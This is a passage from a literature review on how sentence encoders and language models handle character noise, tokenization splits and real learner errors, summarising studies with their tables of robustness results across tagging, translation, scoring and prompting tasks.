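In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) compared how changing letters and deleting words affect nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector, and 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A program either replaced each character with a random one, with probability ε, or deleted each word with probability ε.

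For the embedding models, the main task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The score ρ was the rank correlation between the models' ratings and people's. Tao and colleagues fitted this curve to each model's scores:

ρ(ε) / ρ(0) = A e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

ρ(0) is the score on clean text, k is the decay rate, and 1 − A is the share of the score that remains however much noise there is. A was about 1 for all nine models, so the curve is e^(−kε), which falls by half when ε reaches 0.69/k. The table gives the range across the nine models, with the second row calculated from the fitted rates.

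| Measure | Words deleted | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted decay rate, k | 1.41–1.57 | 5.68–8.70 |
| Noise that halves the fitted score | 44–49% of words | 8–12% of characters |
| Measured score at 10% noise, as a share of the clean score | 87–89% | 51–63% |

The fitted curves are only approximate. At 10% character noise, a rate of 8.70 implies that a model keeps 42% of its score, which is lower than any measured value.

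Tao and colleagues explain the difference by counting how many tokens must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one. At equal rates, character noise changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as word deletion did.

Much of that ratio comes from how the rates are defined. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of being altered, so character noise damages about four times as many words as word noise at the same rate. The difference was smaller for single edits. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

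The number of altered tokens only partly measures the harm. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that disturbed the token sequence equally, deleting words moved the sentence's vector about three times as far as changing letters did. The pieces of a misspelled word therefore seem to keep some useful information that deleting the word removes.

There is good evidence that the tokenizer affects how much wrong letters harm a model's performance. Under word deletion, the nine models' scores fell by similar amounts, with a standard deviation averaging 2.2% of the mean. Under character noise, this figure was 14.2% across all nine models, but only 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups that shared a tokenizer. Models with the same tokenizer often share other features, so this comparison is not conclusive.

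In a further test on the same models, the program altered characters in runs of 12 instead of one at a time, at the same overall rate. This damaged fewer words. The disturbance to the tokens halved, and the variation between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

Random substitutions are a poor imitation of learners' misspellings. A learner who writes "toraditional" keeps most of the letters in order, and the training text may contain the same misspelling from other learners. The error rates are also very different. TOEFL candidates misspelled about 3.4% of their words. If each misspelling has one wrong letter and words average five letters, about 0.7% of characters are wrong. At that rate, the fitted curves imply a loss of only 4% to 6% of the score. This estimate is rough at best, because the curves are for random substitutions and learners' errors are not random.

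### Training that makes a model less sensitive

All nine embedding models had undergone contrastive training, which gives paired sentences similar vectors and other sentences different ones. The usual loss for a sentence is:

L = −log [exp(cos(a, b) / τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(a, b_j) / τ)]

Here a is the sentence's vector, b is its partner's vector, and the sum runs over the partner and a set of unrelated sentences. The constant τ sets how strongly differences in cosine affect the loss. With τ at 0.05, cosines of 0.8 for the partner and 0.7 for a single unrelated sentence give a loss of 0.13. If the two cosines were equal, the loss would be 0.69.

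Tao and colleagues tested the effect of this training on eight encoders that had learned from text in different ways, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Before the training, their decay rates for word deletion ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. After the same short contrastive training on 50,000 sentence pairs, all eight rates were between 1.41 and 1.57. The second sentence in each pair followed logically from the first. A sentence that follows from another often leaves out some of its detail, which may be why the training made the encoders less sensitive to missing words.

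Contrastive training also made the encoders' responses to character noise more alike, but only partly, as the variation between them fell from 29.7% to 13.0%. Such training does not always make a model follow the common curve for word deletion. E5-Mistral, a much larger model, did not follow it, although the paper's list of models describes its training as contrastive.

Training BERT on noisy text made it less sensitive to wrong letters. Tao and colleagues trained two BERT models in the same way, except that for one they replaced half of the sentence pairs with pairs containing a clean sentence and the same sentence with random character changes. That model's decay rate for character noise was 6.2, compared with 8.4 for the other. At 10% noise, it kept 59% of its score on clean text, while the other kept 52%.

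For the language models, the study measured how much the noise changed the predicted probabilities of the next token. The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the probabilities are identical and at most 0.69. At 10% character noise, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. Larger models did not do better. In one series of Qwen2.5 models, the divergence rose from 0.31 with 3 billion parameters to 0.36 with 72 billion. But the measure counts every change in the probabilities, including changes that would not make an answer wrong.

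Training on noisy text reduced the average divergence for character noise from 0.30 to 0.17, but its effect on accuracy was less consistent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two sizes of Qwen2.5 in classifying news by topic and judging sentiment.

| Model and task | Training text | Clean | 5% of characters changed | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news | Clean | 67 | 68 | 67 | 46 |
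| 1.5B, news | Noisy | 68 | 65 | 69 | 59 |
| 1.5B, sentiment | Clean | 90 | 85 | 79 | 57 |
| 1.5B, sentiment | Noisy | 87 | 83 | 77 | 62 |
| 7B, news | Clean | 76 | 78 | 76 | 61 |
| 7B, news | Noisy | 72 | 73 | 73 | 66 |
| 7B, sentiment | Clean | 91 | 88 | 83 | 55 |
| 7B, sentiment | Noisy | 91 | 89 | 88 | 74 |

At 30% noise, which makes text nearly unreadable, the models trained on noisy text were 5 to 19 points more accurate. At 5%, which is still far more than learners produce, they were less accurate in three of the four comparisons. These results give little reason to expect that training on random letters would help with ordinary learner writing.

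### Different pieces with the same spelling

Researchers can make a tokenizer split a correctly spelled word in an unusual way, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", so that the language model receives unfamiliar pieces. This is an easier problem than a misspelling because all the letters are still there, but many experiments on how models handle broken words have used only this kind of change.

In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), Kaplan, Oren and colleagues took words that normally have a single token in Llama2-7B and either split them at random or added a typo by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter. At each layer, they checked whether the vector of the word's last piece was closer to the original word's stored vector than to any other token's.

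At the best layer, about halfway through the model, the original word was the closest match for more than 80% of the correctly spelled words but only about 40% of those with typos. It was the closest match in at least one layer for 93% of the correctly spelled words and 66% of those with typos. So the model often recovers the original word from a misspelling, but much less reliably than from a correctly spelled word split into unusual pieces.

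In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how the same model rebuilds correctly spelled words. Each transformer layer applies self-attention and then a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. Busigin and Pinter compared pairs of split words that share a piece, such as "po/or", which the model rebuilt well, and "err/or", which it rebuilt badly. They then copied the output of one step from the model's run on the well-rebuilt word into its run on the other word.

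When the words shared their last piece, copying the output of self-attention in the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap between failure and success in rebuilding the first word. When they shared their first piece, as in "fo/lder" and "fo/od", copying that output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. It seems that self-attention brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward step combines the two. Twelve models showed this pattern, and in all of them most of this processing happened in the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

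Some splits preserve the model's predictions much better than others. "Ad/vanced" led to nearly the same predictions as the whole word, with likely next words such as "technology". After "advance/d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". A model could misread a misspelled word in the same way if the word's last piece looks like the beginning of another word, but Busigin and Pinter did not test misspellings.

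### Does the model need the rebuilt word?

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether models use these rebuilt words to answer questions. They split correctly spelled questions into single characters and gave them to three models. For each layer they calculated a recovery score:

R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

T is the set of tokens in the normal version of the question, and P is the set of tokens that were among the five best matches for the vector at any position. R is therefore the share of the normal tokens found in the layer. The table shows the range of R, as a percentage at its best layer, across four sets of multiple-choice questions.

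| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Points lost with single characters | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7–96.8 | 3.5–7.8 | 95.7–96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3–95.6 | 2.3–9.1 | 51.1–55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.9–88.6 | 30.8–35.8 | 55.9–71.2 |

Llama had higher recovery scores than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so a model's best recovery score does not show how much accuracy it will lose. How early the model rebuilds the words may matter more. Within a family, models that recovered more words in the early layers generally lost less accuracy, and these were the larger models. On the easiest set of questions, Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion.

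To find out whether the models needed the rebuilt words, Yang and colleagues removed them. At each character of a word, they changed the model's vector h as follows:

h ← h − (h · w) w

Here w is the direction that represents the word in the model's output. If w has length 1, this removes exactly the part of h that points in the word's direction. For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (0, 1), the new vector is (3, 0).

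Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers did this from an early layer onwards, but very little when they started late. Only about a quarter of the words were recoverable in Llama's early layers, yet removing them still lowered accuracy a lot. The models therefore seem to rely on words that they rebuild early. The comparison between layers is not quite even, though, because an intervention that starts earlier also changes more layers.

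In a second test, the researchers stopped the characters of each word from attending to one another. Blocking this attention in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models, which fits Busigin and Pinter's account of the role of self-attention.

### Inside a model that reads a typo

These interventions used only correct spelling. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a typo from the effect of the token split it causes. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". A program inserted a random letter or digit into an important word, so that "young" became "youneg", which was split into the tokens "you" and "neg". For comparison, the researchers also split the correct spelling into the same number of tokens, "y" and "oung".

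They looked for neurons, the individual numbers inside a feed-forward step, that were more active for the typo than for either correct version. In a given set of texts, let s be a neuron's average activity. Its typo score was:

Δ = s(typo) − max(s(clean), s(split))

The researchers then switched off the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three sizes of Gemma 2. The models had originally answered all the clean questions correctly.

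| Model | Clean | Clean, neurons off | One typo | One typo, neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 84 | 86 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 93 | 93 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 96 | 95 | 91 |

Switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. But the loss from switching off the typo neurons was at least as large on clean text as on text with a typo, so they are not dedicated to correcting spelling. Tsuji and colleagues think they also help with general features of grammar and word form.

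Larger models handled typos better in this test, although Tao and colleagues found that noise changed larger models' predictions at least as much as smaller models'. The two results are compatible because a model's probabilities can shift without changing which answer it rates most probable.

### How the disturbance spreads through the layers

If a model repairs a misspelling, its vectors should become more like those for the correct text in later layers. This is hard to measure because the misspelling changes the number of tokens. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared GPT-2's vectors for clean and altered passages layer by layer, after cutting each version to 128 tokens. The similarity was lowest for random characters and keyboard typos. But once a word splits into extra pieces, the 50th tokens of the two versions may belong to different words. As Chan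 and colleagues acknowledge, this mismatch lowers the measured similarity even if the model has processed every word correctly.

Replacing 5% of characters with ones from neighbouring keys changed GPT-2's continuation of the text by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing 5% of words at random changed it by 0.21. But, as in Tao and colleagues' study, changing 5% of characters affects many more than 5% of words.

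Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, avoided the alignment problem by comparing only the vector of the last token in each prompt. They followed OLMo-2-7B through its training, using programming problems as prompts, and measured how far this vector moved when they split the prompt differently or added typos:

x = h(altered) − h(original)

For both kinds of change, the average movement shrank during training in every layer examined except the last, where it grew. So the model gradually learned to give similar vectors to different versions of a prompt, even though it was trained only on the normal splits. The growth in the last layer may be partly due to rescaling of the vector, which is the only difference between that layer and the one before.

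Typos sometimes did less harm than unusual splits. When Jain and colleagues had the finished model attempt each problem several times, it solved more problems from prompts with typos than from correctly spelled prompts with unusual splits. The unusual splits also produced longer token sequences, so they may have broken up more of the text. How much of a prompt is affected can therefore matter more than whether the spelling is correct.

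### Reading characters, bytes or pixels

Some encoders don't use subword tokens. A character encoder has one token for each character, and a byte encoder has one for each of the 256 possible values of a byte. A pixel encoder reads an image of the text in small patches. In a character or byte encoder, one wrong letter usually changes only one of the word's tokens. In a pixel encoder, it changes a small part of the image, though an extra letter also shifts the rest of the line.

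Tao and colleagues gave the character encoder CANINE the same contrastive training as three subword encoders. With 10% of characters changed, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the others kept 49% to 55%. With 10% of words deleted, all four kept 85% to 90%. CANINE's advantage was specific to wrong letters, as expected if it comes from not splitting misspelled words into different subwords.

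The best-controlled comparison is by Altıntaş and colleagues, who trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. They tested the models on easy questions, such as the number of days in a week, and on versions in which people had deliberately put errors. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost, as a share of its accuracy on the clean questions. "Mixed noise" includes typos, scanning errors, missing spaces and lookalike characters. The rows are named after the tokenizers, so the "GPT-4o" row is for a model that uses GPT-4o's tokenizer, not for GPT-4o itself.

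| Tokenizer | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss: spelling (%) | Loss: grammar (%) | Loss: mixed noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 90 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-2 | 95 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 12 | 0 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 | 97 | 18 | 5 | 16 |
| Tekken | 95 | 24 | 8 | 14 |
| Average of all 14 | 95 | 14 | 4 | 15 |

English spelling errors hurt the byte model least, but the model with GPT-2's tokenizer did almost as well, and several others matched or beat the byte model on mixed noise. The English test had only 40 clean questions, so small differences mean little. Grammatical errors did less harm than misspellings on average, perhaps because they usually leave the words, and so the tokens, intact. The errors imitate those of "non-expert speakers", but learners did not write them.

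Processing text as bytes takes more computation because it produces more tokens. ByT5 used 4.40 tokens for an average English word, compared with 1.14 to 1.75 for the other tokenizers. Because self-attention compares every token with every other, a text with three times as many tokens needs nine times as many attention weights. All 14 models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the byte model's training data came to only 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 216 to 477 for the others. This may help explain its lower accuracy on clean questions.

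*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) is one of two designs from 2026 that try to keep the advantages of bytes with less computation. It keeps subword tokens but builds each token's vector from its bytes and their positions. On 110 pairs of prompts with and without typos, a language model's predictions changed less with these vectors than with ordinary token vectors. But the test used only one training run, and the models had just 124 million parameters.

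*Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) describes models that train mostly on compressed text but can read plain bytes when in use. On a coding test, a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind solved 32.9% of the problems, the same as a subword model and more than a pure byte model's 26.2%. When the prompts were altered, it solved 19.1%, compared with 14.9% for the subword model and 18.7% for the byte model. Most of the advantage came from prompts with changed spacing and indentation, so the result is only weak evidence about misspelled words.

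## Do systems do worse on errors that people really made?

Systems usually do worse on text with real errors, but most studies of such errors have found losses of only a few points. In the strongest design, researchers run the same system on a learner's sentence and on a human correction of it, so any difference in score comes from the corrector's changes.

### What a correction can hide

The comparison works only if the corrector restored what the writer meant. In *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance*, Horbach, Ding and Zesch cite a student who wrote that students "could have impared the experiment". The closest English word is "impaired", but the exam question asked how to improve the experiment, so the student must have meant "improved". A corrector who chose "impaired" would have reversed the meaning.

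Two annotators corrected misspellings in the answers to two of the exam questions. They chose the same correction for 86% of the words that both considered wrong. Almost 3% of the misspellings in the test answers were too garbled to correct, such as "slurhnf". Grammatical errors probably leave more room for disagreement, because there is often more than one way to correct a sentence.

The reference answers can also distort the result. Suppose a learner writes "I like the dog", and a corrector who thinks the learner meant dogs in general changes it to "I like dogs". If the reference translation is made from the corrected sentence, a faithful translation of the original loses points. The measured loss then includes the corrector's change of meaning as well as any mistakes by the system.

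### Tagging and parsing

*Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (Berzak, Spadine and colleagues, 2016) avoids much of the problem with references by labelling both the original and corrected versions of each sentence by hand. Its Treebank of Learner English contains 5,124 sentences from FCE by speakers of ten first languages. Each sentence has at least one error other than spelling or punctuation, and the average sentence has 19 words and 2.67 errors. The labels give each word's part of speech, the word it depends on, and the relation between the two, such as subject or object.

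The annotators labelled grammatical errors literally. In "when you shopping", for example, they marked "shopping" as an "-ing" form, although the correction is "shop". But they labelled misspellings according to the correction, so "where" in "we where invited" counts as a verb, and a tagger that gives it the usual adverb label is marked wrong. Reviewers accepted 97.0% of the relation labels on the original sentences and 97.2% on the corrected ones, so people could label the originals almost as consistently as the corrections.

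The table gives results on 500 test sentences for a part-of-speech tagger and a statistical parser, which finds the links between words. The figures are percentages of words labelled correctly. For parsing, a word counts as correct only if both the link and the relation are right.

| Training text | Tagging, original | Tagging, corrected | Parsing, original | Parsing, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
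| Standard web text | 94.3 | 95.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Learner sentences | 94.9 | 95.2 | 83.4 | 85.6 |
| Both | 95.8 | 96.5 | 86.3 | 88.3 |

Scores were on average 0.6 points lower for tagging and 2.2 points lower for parsing on the original learner sentences than on the corrected ones. Only the tools trained solely on web text were the same for both tests. The other tools' training data also included learner sentences, which were original for the original test and corrected for the corrected test.

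A loss of 2.2 points is small for text in which about 16% of the words were marked as wrong, a share inferred from the parser's scores on words inside and outside the error marks. Training on learner sentences as well as web text improved parsing of the original sentences by 4.8 points, more than twice the loss from errors, although part of this gain comes from differences in how the two collections label certain words.

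Berzak and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Geertzen and colleagues (2013), which found a gap of 8.8 points between learner sentences with errors and other learner sentences without them. Longer sentences tend to contain more errors and are also harder to parse, so some of the gap between different sentences is due to length rather than errors. In the treebank, parsing scores fell as the share of wrong words in a sentence rose, but scores on the corrected versions of the same sentences stayed almost constant.

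The effect was larger in Lin and colleagues' study of learner Chinese, where systems lost 3.6 to 5.4 points in labelling who did what to whom. That task depends on a sentence's meaning as well as its structure.

### Translation

To test translation, Anastasopoulos and colleagues had two professional translators put 1,501 learner sentences from JFLEG into Spanish. The translators saw only the uncorrected sentences and were told to convey the intended meaning without copying the errors, so the Spanish references do not depend on the corrections.

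The study's transformer translated better than its LSTM system, but errors lowered both systems' scores on the test sentences by 2.4 BLEU points. The transformer scored 26.2 on the original sentences and an average of 28.6 on four corrected versions. (The text of the published paper gives the loss as 3.1, a figure from an earlier version, but its table and abstract support 2.4.) On the development sentences, the transformer scored 31.1 on the originals and 32.4 on the corrections, a difference of 1.3.

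The choice of corrector affected the score about as much as the errors did. On the development sentences, the four corrected versions scored between 31.5 and 33.3, so the loss from errors ranged from 0.4 to 2.2 points depending on the corrector. JFLEG's correctors rewrote sentences for fluency, which probably widened these differences.

Synthetic errors could do more damage than these real ones. The transformer lost 3.7 points on a news test when a program switched one noun between singular and plural in almost every sentence. It lost 2.4 points from all the errors in the JFLEG test sentences combined. However, the two tests use different texts, and about 14% of the JFLEG sentences contain no errors. The news test also counts faithful translations of the altered nouns as wrong, as it did for the LSTM system.

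Anastasopoulos and colleagues also trained a transformer on clean sentences plus copies with five kinds of synthetic error. It scored only 1.0 point lower on the original JFLEG test sentences than on the corrected versions, partly because it got worse at translating the corrected versions. Its score on the originals rose by only 0.6, to 26.8, while its score on the corrected versions fell by 0.8, to 27.8.

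### Scoring the content of answers

If a system grades exam answers only for content, correcting their spelling should not change its accuracy. Horbach and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the ten questions in ASAP, the collection of short answers by American high-school students. For classifiers that used words and letter sequences, agreement with human graders, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.68 both before and after people corrected the non-word misspellings in the test answers. Classifiers that used only whole words scored 0.66 in both cases, so letter sequences cannot be the main reason misspellings did so little harm.

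One possible reason is that students often make the same mistakes. Answers to a question about stretching plastics contained "streched" 117 times. A classifier can learn to associate this misspelling with good answers, as it would any other word.

Horbach and colleagues tested this idea by adding misspellings to the answers with a program that either changed letters at random or inserted misspellings that students had actually made, in proportion to how often they had made them. At the same error rate, the random misspellings lowered agreement more. The realistic version may be too easy, since it contains only misspellings that the annotators had already found, and new students would make others. The researchers expect the true effect to lie between the two.

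Riordan and colleagues found that a recurrent network did better when they trained and tested it on automatically corrected answers rather than the original ones. The table gives the results for the network that used only word vectors.

| Collection | Words misspelled | Kappa, original | Kappa, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 4.0% | 0.756 | 0.766 |
| Classroom answers | 2.6% | 0.776 | 0.782 |
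| Long answers by adults | 1.7% | 0.508 | 0.659 |

The large gain on the adults' answers is hard to explain, because those answers had the lowest rate of misspelling. It also conflicts with the study's statistical analysis, in which correction reduced the error in the predicted scores by only about 0.6%, a reduction that was not quite statistically significant. The mean squared error reported alongside the kappa, however, fell by 27%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the smaller gains in the other two collections are a better guide to the effect of spelling.

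Neither study focused on L2 writers, who might repeat each other's misspellings less often, especially in a class with many first languages. A classifier would then have fewer chances to learn those misspellings.

### Errors modelled on learner corpora

Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, used errors that fall between real and synthetic. They measured how often eight kinds of error occurred in correction corpora for English, Czech, German and Russian. The kinds were missing accents, wrong capitals, misspellings, wrong prefixes or suffixes, common substitutions such as "a" for "the", and mistakes in punctuation, spacing and word order. Each group of writers had its own set of error probabilities.

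To alter a text, a program draws an error rate for each sentence from the range found in the corpus, so some sentences get many errors and others few or none. It then inserts errors according to the profile. Researchers can raise or lower the overall rate without changing the mix of errors.

The frequencies are therefore realistic, but the individual errors may not be. The program misspells words by changing letters at random or substituting a similar real word, and has no information about which words learners find difficult. It would produce "toraditional" only by chance. It also alters standard test sets rather than learners' essays.

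Scores on tagging and parsing, finding names, and translation fell roughly linearly as the share of altered tokens rose to 30%. At the same error rate, errors from a Czech learner profile and a Czech native profile lowered translation scores by similar amounts. Náplava and colleagues conclude that the number of errors matters far more than the mix of error types. If so, second-language writing is harder for these systems mainly because it contains more errors. The share of altered tokens was 27.1% for the Czech learner profile, 11.3% for the English learner profile and 6.4% for the native Czech profile.

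Some kinds of error are still more harmful than others. In the translation tests by Anastasopoulos and colleagues, noun-number errors did far more damage than agreement errors. Each profile combines several kinds of error, so such differences may largely average out.

The effect of errors depended heavily on the task. With errors at the Czech learner rate, a tagger made 8 times as many mistakes as on clean text. A lemmatiser, which gives the dictionary form of each word, made 20 times as many, because it has to produce the correct letters from a misspelled word. These multiples are large partly because both tools made few mistakes on clean text. Finding names depended heavily on capitals. Putting a whole English test into lower case reduced the F1 score from 91.7 to 49.0. In German, which capitalises all nouns, the score fell only from 82.7 to 73.6.

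The study also includes a test with real errors. Users of the translation website Reverso had written 2,223 Czech sentences, which people then corrected and translated into English. A transformer trained on clean text scored 50.9 BLEU on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the originals. This 7.6-point loss is much larger than the one on JFLEG. The users may have included many native speakers, who often leave out Czech accents when writing informally. In another of the study's tests, removing all accents lowered the score by about 10 points. Náplava and colleagues do not say whether the translators worked from the original or the corrected sentences, so part of the loss may come from the references.

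A second transformer, trained partly on text with modelled errors, scored 47.0 on the original sentences and 50.5 on the corrected ones. Here the gap narrowed mostly because the system translated the faulty sentences better, so the modelled errors must have had a good deal in common with the real ones.

### Real misspellings in clean sentences

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, inserted individual real misspellings into clean test sentences. They took the misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history in six languages. They treated a word as a misspelling if an editor had replaced it with another that differed by one letter. This gave them 9,370 English pairs of misspelled and corrected words.

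The method misses swapped letters, as in "teh", because it counts these as two changes. It may also mistakenly include edits that are not spelling corrections, such as changing "vote" to "votes". The misspellings come from Wikipedia contributors, not specifically from L2 writers, and a program chose where to put them.

The researchers tested nine models with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding names, and classifying requests to a digital assistant. They first fine-tuned each model on clean text. The table gives the results for English on the first task, where the program had altered 14% of the tokens. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the last column divides the drop in accuracy by the model's clean accuracy minus 33.3.

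| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.2 billion | 82.6 | 10.6 | 22% |
| XLM-R | 0.3 billion | 84.8 | 9.6 | 19% |
| mT5 | 0.3 billion | 73.9 | 8.1 | 20% |
| mT5 | 0.6 billion | 84.5 | 10.2 | 20% |
| mT5 | 1 billion | 88.8 | 8.4 | 15% |
| mT5 | 3 billion | 90.1 | 7.0 | 12% |
| BLOOM | 7 billion | 89.5 | 7.1 | 13% |
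| Falcon | 7 billion | 90.7 | 6.1 | 11% |
| mT5 | 13 billion | 91.3 | 5.3 | 9% |

On this task, larger models did lose less. The smallest mT5 model looks like an exception, but it had less accuracy to lose.

Model size was a poorer guide to robustness across all three tasks. Averaged over tasks and languages, the 13-billion-parameter mT5 lost 2.3 points, the least of any model, but BLOOM lost 4.3 and Falcon 3.7, more than the far smaller mBERT and XLM-R. The smallest mT5 lost 2.5 points, less than every other mT5 except the largest, although Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, who report these averages, describe it as the most vulnerable of its family.

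BLOOM and Falcon did badly mainly at finding names, where BLOOM lost over 8 points and Falcon nearly 5, compared with about 2 for mT5. The researchers suggest that models trained to predict the next word are less suited to this task. The task also used typing slips simulated by a program rather than real errors, because Wikipedia's edit history contained few misspelled names.

Scores for classifying requests fell by less than one point, even though the program had altered 14% of the English tokens in that task too. A request to play a song probably contains several words that indicate its purpose, whereas a single word can determine whether one sentence follows from another.

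### Prompts by native and non-native writers

*Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) examines whether chatbots give L2 writers worse answers. It uses 12,519 prompts from 124 people, about two-thirds of them written by non-native English speakers. The writers saw a task with part of the prompt missing, together with the answer the model was supposed to give, and wrote the missing part themselves. In one task, they wrote a short food review that should lead the model to a particular star rating.

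Five of the ten tasks had objectively correct answers, such as choosing the sentence that makes a story coherent. On these, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native writers and 93% for non-native writers. Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen1.5-7B also did significantly better for native writers, though by a point or less. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant difference. GPT-4o's gap widened to about two points when people who had learned English from native speakers in countries such as Britain and the United States were compared with everyone else.

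The food reviews gave the opposite result. All five models predicted the intended rating more accurately for non-native writers, with a difference of seven points for GPT-4o. The models often rated native writers' reviews higher than the writers had intended. Reusens and colleagues suggest that cultural differences are responsible.

On the four text-generation tasks, the models again scored higher overall with prompts by non-native writers. The score measured how closely a model's output matched its output for the original prompt, which favours writers who stay close to the original wording. For example, the paraphrasing task included a sentence about how, in times of rapid change, "those who lag behind fall into irrelevance". A non-native speaker wrote "In this fast changing ages, whoever is lagging becomes irrelevant", which contains an error but keeps the structure. Native speakers tended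 to rephrase more freely, which could make the model's output differ more from the reference output.

Reusens and colleagues then added an instruction to respond as if the user were a native or non-native speaker, and tested both the correct label and the wrong one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the objective tasks.

| Model | Native writers: no label | "Native" | "Non-native" | Non-native writers: no label | "Native" | "Non-native" |
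|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82 | 84 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87 | 87 | 85 | 86 | 86 | 84 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87 | 88 | 63 | 87 | 87 | 63 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 83 | 83 | 83 | 82 | 83 | 82 |

Sonnet's accuracy fell by 24 points when the label was "non-native", whoever had written the prompt, so the label must have caused the fall, not the writing. Sonnet had started to answer in other languages, including Spanish for 668 prompts, regardless of the writer's first language. Haiku often explained its choice instead of stating it, which the automatic marking could count as wrong. Much of the loss therefore came from the form of the answers. These are all older models, and the label already had no effect on GPT-4o.

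The small differences without a label cannot be attributed to errors alone. Most of the writers rated their English at C1 or C2, the two highest levels of the European scale, so many prompts may have contained few errors. Non-native writers also wrote longer summaries of news articles, averaging 66 words compared with 59 for native writers, and the two groups' food reviews seem to have differed in tone. Dialect, word choice and knowledge of the topic could all affect a model's answer even when every sentence is grammatical. The researchers did not isolate the effect of errors, which would have required correcting only the errors in the non-native prompts and running the same models again.

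## How much accuracy do large language models lose on prompts with learner-style errors?

Reusens and colleagues found that GPT-4o was only about one percentage point less accurate on prompts written by non-native speakers than on prompts written by native speakers. Losses were much larger in experiments in which a program rewrote the prompts. In the most detailed of these, GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points on school arithmetic problems. But the rewriting probably spoiled many of the problems, for example by removing words needed to solve them, so the loss is a poor measure of how well the model handles learners' English.

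### Four versions of each question

*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on the same questions in clean English, rewritten in the style of English-as-a-second-language (ESL) learners, with typos, and with both changes. Two of the models are large (GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2) and two are much smaller (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B).

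Three of the six tests have fixed answers. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. The other three are open-ended. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer follows explicit instructions. In MT-Bench, a language model grades each reply in a conversation from 0 to 5. In AlpacaFarm, a language model chooses between the reply and a fixed reference reply.

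Liu and colleagues rewrote text to imitate beginners with eight different first languages, and they used typos at three rates. For the combined version, they added typos to the rewritten text. They describe all of these as controlled test conditions, not as samples of how any group writes.

### How the programs make errors

The learner-style rewriting came from a program that Lee, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Trans-EnV* (2025). To decide which errors to imitate, they ran a grammar checker on texts from three learner corpora and sorted the results into 42 categories. They used statistical tests to find the categories that were unusually common among speakers of each first language at a given level. This gave about ten features per language, which for Arabic speakers include leaving out prepositions, verbs and subjects.

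To rewrite a question, the program first has a language model replace advanced words with simpler ones. The model then applies the features one at a time, in random order, following written instructions on how to tell whether each feature fits the sentence and how to make the change. After each change, a second language model compares the result with the original and rejects the change if the meaning seems different. The program applies a feature wherever it fits, so the errors can be much more frequent than in learners' own writing.

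The typos came from MulTypo, a program that Zhao, Liu and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025). Its error rate is the number of typos per word, so a rate of 0.1 means one typo for every ten words. The chance of picking a word w depends on its length in letters, |w|:

P(w) = √|w| / Σ √|w′|

The sum runs over all the words in the text. A nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. The program halves a word's weight after each typo, which spreads the errors out.

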